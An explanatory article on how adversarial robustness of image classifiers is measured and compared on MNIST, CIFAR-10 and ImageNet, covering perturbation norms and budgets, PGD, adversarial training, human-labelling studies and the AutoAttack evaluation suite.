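# Adversarial robustness benchmarks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: how accuracies are measured, reported and compared

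## What a robust accuracy figure means

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Evaluators ordinarily test it on labelled images kept out of its training and count the correct answers. This count doesn't measure the classifier's weakness to small, deliberate changes, often too small for a person to notice, that can make it return a wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image by up to a fixed amount. It depends on the model, the test images, the amount of change allowed and how hard the evaluator searched for damaging changes.

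### The three datasets

Much of the published work uses three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). "ImageNet" here means the 1,000-class selection of web photographs from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built.

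| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | varies; often resized to 224 × 224, colour |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 at 224 × 224 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Images used for testing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000, or a subset |
| Stored pixel values | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 per colour | 0 to 255 per colour |

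The ImageNet competition's organisers keep the labels of its 100,000 test images secret, so researchers test on the 50,000 validation images instead. Some strong attacks are too slow to run on that many images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, therefore used the same 5,000 randomly chosen validation images for every model. The choice of subset matters on MNIST too. LeCun and colleagues warn that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so an evaluator who attacks only the first thousand to save time will probably report too high a figure.

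Most evaluators divide the stored pixel values by 255, which puts them between 0 and 1. A change of 8/255 is then a change of eight brightness steps out of 255. Some papers keep the original scale and write the same change as 8.

### An image that fools a network

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. For each number in the image, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person still sees the same panda. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

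The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Some of the changes that benchmarks allow are easy to see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) explicitly corrects the misunderstanding that adversarial changes must, by definition, be invisible.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how such tiny changes can matter. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This total grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 0.007, the output moves as far as if a single input with an average-sized weight had changed by more than 1,000.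 The argument is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that it also applies to deep networks, and their main evidence was that an attack based on it worked.

Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel, so testing a model on noisy images is a poor substitute for attacking it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general problem with a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

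### Norms, budgets and threat models

Write x for the original image, as a list of numbers, and δ for the list of changes, so that the altered image is x + δ. Benchmarks mostly measure the size of δ in one of two ways:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm, and it has no meaning without that norm. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to eight steps. Shifting all of them by eight steps produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 limits the combined change, so the attacker can move a single number by half the full brightness range or every number by a little over two steps.

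The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker that Carlini and colleagues divide into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is usually to make the network output any wrong label, though a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The attacker can usually change only the pixels, within the bound set by the norm and the budget, and cannot tamper with the network's weights or training data.

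Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the value of every parameter and the full defence, including any step that transforms the image first and any rule that combines several models' outputs. A black-box attacker has none of this information and may only be able to submit images and read the model's answers. Even against a white-box attacker, a defence may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key. For example, if it draws fresh random numbers for each image, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. Evaluations assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes. A model that resists every white-box attack also resists every black-box attack within the same budget, but resisting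 every black-box attack doesn't guarantee resistance to white-box ones.

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within an L∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. A high robust accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a model will withstand real attacks than a low one is that it will fail.

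### The formula

Let f(x) be the label that the model returns for x, and let the test set consist of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an image and its correct label. Then

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. δ must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clean accuracy is the same expression with δ fixed at zero. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, an image the model misclassifies unaltered also counts as a failure in robust accuracy, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

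In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent definition. They find the smallest change to each image that makes the model err, then count the images for which that change is larger than ε.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because the model must classify an image correctly for every allowed δ. With 8-bit pixels and an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values. One image can therefore have up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, which is a 3,780-digit number, too many to test. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy under norm limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so evaluators estimate it from above or from below.

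An attack estimates robust accuracy from above by searching for a harmful δ. Finding one proves that the image is not robust. If the search fails, the evaluator counts the image as robust, although the attack may have missed a harmful δ. Each miss raises the score, so accuracy under attack is at least as high as true robust accuracy on the same images, provided the attack's code keeps within the budget. A high figure can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and, as Scionis and colleagues stress, readers cannot tell which from the figure alone.

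A proof errs in the opposite direction. Certification methods analyse the whole allowed region mathematically and, for some images, guarantee that the label cannot change within it. The share of test images with a correct label and such a guarantee is the certified accuracy. An image without a guarantee may still be robust, because the mathematics relies on approximations that can be too pessimistic. Together:

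certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The lower estimate, from certification, is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained for certification. Croce and colleagues give this as their reason for ranking models only by their accuracy under attack.

### Ten images

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten images with a quick, weak attack and a slower, stronger one, and also tries to prove that the model is robust on each image.

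| Image | Unaltered | After weak attack | After strong attack | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right | right | right | yes |
| 3, 4 | right | right | right | no |
| 5, 6 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 8, 9 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

Clean accuracy is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Under the weak attack, the model still classifies images 1 to 6 correctly, which gives 60%. Under the strong attack, it classifies images 1 to 4 and image 7 correctly, which gives 50%. But the weak attack broke image 7, so that image is not robust. Only images 1 to 4 survive both attacks, so the figure to report is 40%. Averaging the two accuracies would give 55%, which is not a useful measure. AutoAttack, the standard test, also counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks.

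The proofs cover two of the ten images, so certified accuracy is 20% and the true robust accuracy lies between 20% and 40%. Images 3 and 4 remain undecided because they survived the attack but have no proof. The denominator also matters, because dividing the four survivors by the nine images the model classified correctly before the attack, instead of by all ten, would raise the figure from 40% to 44%.

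### Projected gradient descent

The panda attack is called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one step of the full size ε:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, which is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label y. θ stands for the model's parameters, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible attack. It takes one long step, and the direction that raises the loss at the start may no longer do so partway through.

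Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the direction each time. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up or down according to the gradient's sign.
4. Project back: cut any value that is now more than ε from the original, and any value outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.
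5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check the label. For a stronger attack, start again from another random point.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For example, suppose a pixel has value 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start moves the pixel to 103 and the gradient stays positive, the attack raises it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

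*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the reference attack, and its results show how much one model's robust accuracy can fall as the attack gets stronger. Its CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, a single network scored 93.2% under forty steps of PGD and 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts.

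More attack effort might not have lowered the figures much further. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence covered only the networks they had trained, and they conceded that rare points with much higher loss might exist. The argument also depends on the gradients being useful to an attacker, which some defences prevent.

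### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as a training method. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. The next batch is attacked using the updated network. Danskin's theorem justifies updating at the attacker's solution when the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

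Training on adversarial examples predates this formulation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same one-step attack they used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of changes FGSM makes but had no robustness to PGD.

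Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. That loss of about eight points comes with a considerable gain in robustness, since ordinary training gives almost no protection. Croce and colleagues list a standard CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5.

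## Choosing the norm and the perturbation size for each dataset

Ideally, a perturbation budget would admit every change too slight to matter and exclude any change that turns the image into a picture of something else. In practice most evaluators take the budget that earlier papers used, so that they can compare results. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the customary budgets are:

| | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
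|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|.

### Where the budgets come from

The L∞ budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 come mainly from a paper by Mądry and colleagues, who used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier attacked MNIST with a budget of 0.25, according to *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but gave no argument that their two budgets do so. They also invited other researchers to attack their networks in a public challenge, which probably helped make these budgets standard.

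On MNIST, 0.3 was also near the largest budget at which early adversarial training worked. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the same network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed above 0.3, where the perturbations are plainly visible. The training procedure seems to have caused the failure, because Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained the same architecture at 0.4 and measured 90% accuracy under PGD at that budget. They used a weaker attack during the first pass through the training images.

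A firmer limit on the L∞ budget is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, because an attacker who may change every value by that much can turn any image uniformly grey. A classifier that sees the same grey square every time can be right about only one class, which is about a tenth of the images on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Accuracy well above chance at a budget of 0.5 or more therefore shows that the attack failed. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

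In late 2020, the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed 45 defended CIFAR-10 models at L∞ 8/255 and eight at L2 0.5. Its maintainers started with these two norms because researchers had studied them most. At least six of the L∞ entries carried a note that their developers had used 0.031, about 7.9/255. The difference is tiny, but it favours the model if the evaluator attacks at 0.031 and reports the result as 8/255.

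The other budgets are harder to trace to a first use or a stated reason. On ImageNet, 4/255 is at least used for both training and testing. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four robust ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, all trained by their developers at 4/255. RobustBench ranks its ImageNet models at the same budget.

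### Converting between norms

For an image of d numbers, the L∞ and L2 sizes of any change satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The right-hand side is an equality when every number moves by the same amount. The L∞ region is a cube around the original image, and such a change sits at one of its corners, at an L2 distance of ε√d:

- MNIST: 0.3 × √784 = 8.4
- CIFAR-10: 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74
- ImageNet at 224 × 224: 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1

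An L2 budget of ε spread evenly over all d values of an image changes each one by ε/√d. For CIFAR-10's L2 budget of 0.5, this is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. An L1 budget spread evenly changes each value by ε/d. The attacker can also concentrate either budget on a few values. The table below shows both extremes, with ImageNet images at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Budget | Even change per value, in steps of 1/255 | L2 length of the even change | Values the attacker could switch fully between 0 and 1 instead |
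|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 12 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 12 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| ImageNet, L2 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| ImageNet, L1 40 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 40 |

Each CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour values, so an L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white. Spread evenly over the whole image, the same budget changes each value by a single brightness step. L1 attacks are therefore dangerous mainly when they concentrate on a few pixels.

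The L2 column does not rank the settings by difficulty, because neither the L∞ 8/255 region nor the L2 0.5 region contains the other. The corners of the L∞ cube are more than three times as far from the image as the surface of the L2 ball, while the ball includes a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget allows. Robustness under one norm therefore guarantees robustness under the other only for smaller perturbations. A model that is robust on a CIFAR-10 image at L2 0.5 is also robust on it at L∞ 2.3/255, because a cube of that size fits inside the ball. Robustness at L∞ 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an L2 distance of 8/255, or 0.031.

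A network that is robust under one norm can be weak under another. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under several norms. Its accuracy was 88% at L∞ 0.3 but only 35% at L2 1.5, which is less than a fifth of the L2 distance to a corner of the L∞ ball. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount, compared with 19% for an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues, using PGD, had reported good L2 robustness for this network even at 4.5. Schott and colleagues got their lower figure largely from an attack that uses no gradients, so robustness under a second norm needs to be measured with attacks suited to that norm.

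Perturbation budgets are also hard to compare across datasets because the images differ in size. ImageNet's L∞ budget is half of CIFAR-10's per value, but the corner of its L∞ ball is three and a half times as far from the original image in L2, because a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values. ImageNet's L2 budget of 3.0 is six times CIFAR-10's 0.5, but it allows a slightly smaller average change per value. Matching CIFAR-10's average change would take a budget √49 = 7 times as large, or 3.5.

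Papers should report the input size with any L2 or L1 budget on ImageNet. If one evaluator tests a model on 224 × 224 images and another uses 448 × 448 images, an L2 budget of 3.0 allows half as much average change per value in the second test. An L∞ budget allows the same maximum change per value at any image size, though a larger image gives the attacker more values to change.

### Why 0.3 on MNIST is easier than it looks

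MNIST's L∞ budget is almost ten times CIFAR-10's, yet the networks of Mądry and colleagues scored 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Much of the difference arises because MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, which a classifier can exploit by first rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a background pixel with value 0 can rise only to 0.3, and a pixel in the middle of a pen stroke with value 1 can fall only to 0.7. Rounding at 0.5 returns both to their original values before the image reaches the network. Only a pixel that starts between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold.

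*Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. By these figures, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can flip about 60 of an image's 784 pixels after the pixels are rounded to 0 or 1. The number rises to about 80 with a limit of 0.4, and to all 784 with a limit of 0.5.

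To test how far rounding alone would go, Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on rounded images, without adversarial training, and attacked it at L∞ 0.3. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, so they substituted an approximate one and also ran attacks that need none. The network kept 64% accuracy, while the same kind of network without rounding fell to 0%. Adversarial training reached 88%, but the median size of the smallest successful change was 0.34 for both the rounded network and the adversarially trained one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that adding a thresholding layer gave nearly the best robustness then known at a smaller budget of 0.1.

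Adversarial training seems to produce the same thresholding without anyone building it in. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter passes on a pixel only if the pixel's value exceeds a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels don't affect its output. When the researchers tried building this and the network's other features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. Schott and colleagues measured 64% for hard rounding, so the details of the thresholding evidently matter.

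None of this applies to photographs, where intermediate pixel values carry much of the content. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) say in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that MNIST is typically a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, both for this reason and because its classes are so well separated. They also show two images, which a person reads as a one and a four, that become identical after rounding at 0.5, so a network that receives only the rounded image must give both the same label.

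### Changes that alter what people see

The one and the four are a problem for the definition of robust accuracy, which assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST.

Their automated attack does not use the classifier under test. For each digit, it applies small rotations, shifts and rescalings to training images of other classes and searches for a close match. It then moves the original towards that match as far as the budget permits. The researchers made 100 such images at each L∞ budget. One researcher also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a label that differed from the original label.

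| L∞ budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling does not explain these figures.

At a budget of 0.3, a classifier that labels every image as people do would be marked wrong on at least 21% of the images in the automated sample, so its robust accuracy there could be at most 79%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89%. The samples are small, but they show clearly enough that above roughly 80%, a higher MNIST score at this budget means that the model ignores more changes that people can see.

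Tramèr and colleagues took a published model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4 and ran it on their altered images. On the automated set, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people chose 63% of the time. On the handmade set, it matched 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% is sound, but it guarantees the original label, which is often no longer correct for the altered image.

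Robust training made such errors more common. Of the automatically generated images at 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so a smaller budget reduces the problem but does not remove it.

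For photographs, most of the examples they collect use budgets well above the usual ones. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers, and changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. On ImageNet, 16/255 is enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are also an ImageNet class. In their own experiment, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, more than six times the usual 3.0, and showed that the bird stays easy to recognise under random noise of the same L2 size. These cases are a reason not to raise the budgets, but they do not settle whether 8/255 is already too large.

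### People and the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation size, L∞ 8/255. Their best model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack at this size and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 altered images, marked their confidence in each answer as low or high, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

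The three people's average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly. This implies they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

The attack doesn't account for all of the missing ten points. If the 25% is a difference in percentage points, people misread about 11% of these images before anyone altered them, or roughly 300 images and three points of the total. The model had failed on these images, so they probably include many of the blurriest and oddest in the test set.

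Bartoldson and colleagues also classified each altered image as valid or invalid, counting it as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable animal or object of another class. In the rest, people could no longer make out the labelled object.

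Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from the same team are weak evidence for a precise figure. The estimate probably overstates how well people do in one respect, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would most confuse a person. The estimate also depends on which model is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one. A weak model fails after changes that don't affect how a person labels the image, so the share of invalid images should grow as models improve.

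Adversarial training can have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks somewhat like a dog after the ten-step PGD attack they used in training. A network trained on such an image learns to label it a horse.

### The case for fixed budgets

One response would be to replace the norms with a distance that tracks human judgement, so that every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. With it, one could classify every image correctly by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example, so the benchmark would no longer be needed.

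Another response is to have people check the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid ones, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. This gives a fairer idea of how far the model is from human performance, but it is hard to use as a standard test because the 727 images became invalid when AutoAttack altered them to attack one particular model. An attack on another model would invalidate different images, so each new entry would need fresh human labels, and its score would depend on who supplied them.

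A norm limit is crude, but a few lines of code can check it and every laboratory gets the same answer. Models for photographs also still fail to meet the standard it sets. On CIFAR-10, human accuracy is estimated at about 90%, compared with 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, so most of the model's remaining errors are on images that people can still label. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues still call robustness within a norm limit a useful benchmark task. MNIST at 0.3 is an exception because scores have already passed the level that a classifier with human judgement could reach, so a further gain is poor evidence of a better defence.

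Scionis and colleagues call the single reference budget arbitrary and show that rankings change when the budget changes. An evaluator can keep the same norms and report results at several budgets, including the customary one for comparison with older work.

A fixed budget also limits what a good score can show, because it tests only whether labels stay stable close to the test images. A model can pass and still draw its categories quite differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers favoured different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers in the disagreeing pairs matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The test was deliberately harsh,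 since the researchers optimised the images to split those classifiers. But 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images agreed with people only 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

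## Running the attack, and when the standard one is not enough

With PGD, the evaluator chooses the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) fixed these choices in advance with AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks with the same settings on every model. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. Several models that did well under AutoAttack later scored much lower under an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested.

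### The four attacks

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD, or APGD, using the cross-entropy loss. APGD steps and projects like PGD, but each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, and the program adjusts the step size as it goes. The step starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

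- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. It explores the allowed region with long steps early on, then refines the best point with shorter ones.

On 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, APGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best. Changing the loss to the one AutoAttack uses in its second attack made a much bigger difference, lowering the average to 48.53%.

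The trouble with cross-entropy comes from the way a classifier produces probabilities. It computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

When p_y is very close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0, and the computer may round them all to 0. The attack then has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label.

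Croce and Hein showed this effect on a published CIFAR-10 model whose input gradients were almost all zero. PGD barely lowered the model's accuracy at first, but lowered it far more once they divided the logits by a constant.

Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

Here z_π₁ is the largest logit and z_π₃ the third largest. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the formula contains only differences between logits.

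Suppose a three-class model gives the correct class a logit of 5 and the others 3 and 1. The DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and the probability of the correct class is about 0.87. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.5, but the probabilities of the wrong classes fall to at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero.

The second attack in AutoAttack is APGD with a targeted version of this loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

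Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the original would keep the loss at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class. AutoAttack runs this attack nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. This covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

AutoAttack next runs the targeted version of FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack. Unlike APGD, which looks for any error within the budget, FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the evaluator then checks whether that change fits the budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class by a flat surface. The untargeted version considers the boundaries with all the other classes at once, which takes too much memory and time with ImageNet's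 1,000 classes. AutoAttack again uses nine target classes, with 100 steps for each.

Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image, checks the model's scores and keeps each change that helps the attack, with up to 5,000 tries per image. If the model still classifies an image correctly after all of AutoAttack, that image has been through 1,900 steps of gradient-based attack and 5,000 random changes.

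### Combining the results

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so an image counts toward the combined worst-case accuracy only if every attack fails on it. The rows below, from Croce and Hein, give accuracies in per cent for six published models. The MNIST budget is L∞ 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

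| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
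| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Every attack except targeted APGD fails badly on at least one of these models. Cross-entropy APGD barely lowers the accuracy of the level-set model, the one with vanishing gradients. FAB finds no adversarial examples for the k-Winners-Take-All model, and Square Attack leaves the Jacobian model at 71% accuracy, although its robust accuracy is close to zero. On the bilateral model, accuracy under the combined attacks is almost two points lower than under the best single attack because different attacks succeed on different images.

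AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 models without random components. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than that of a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes much more computation. Some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images, which may explain a small part of these differences.

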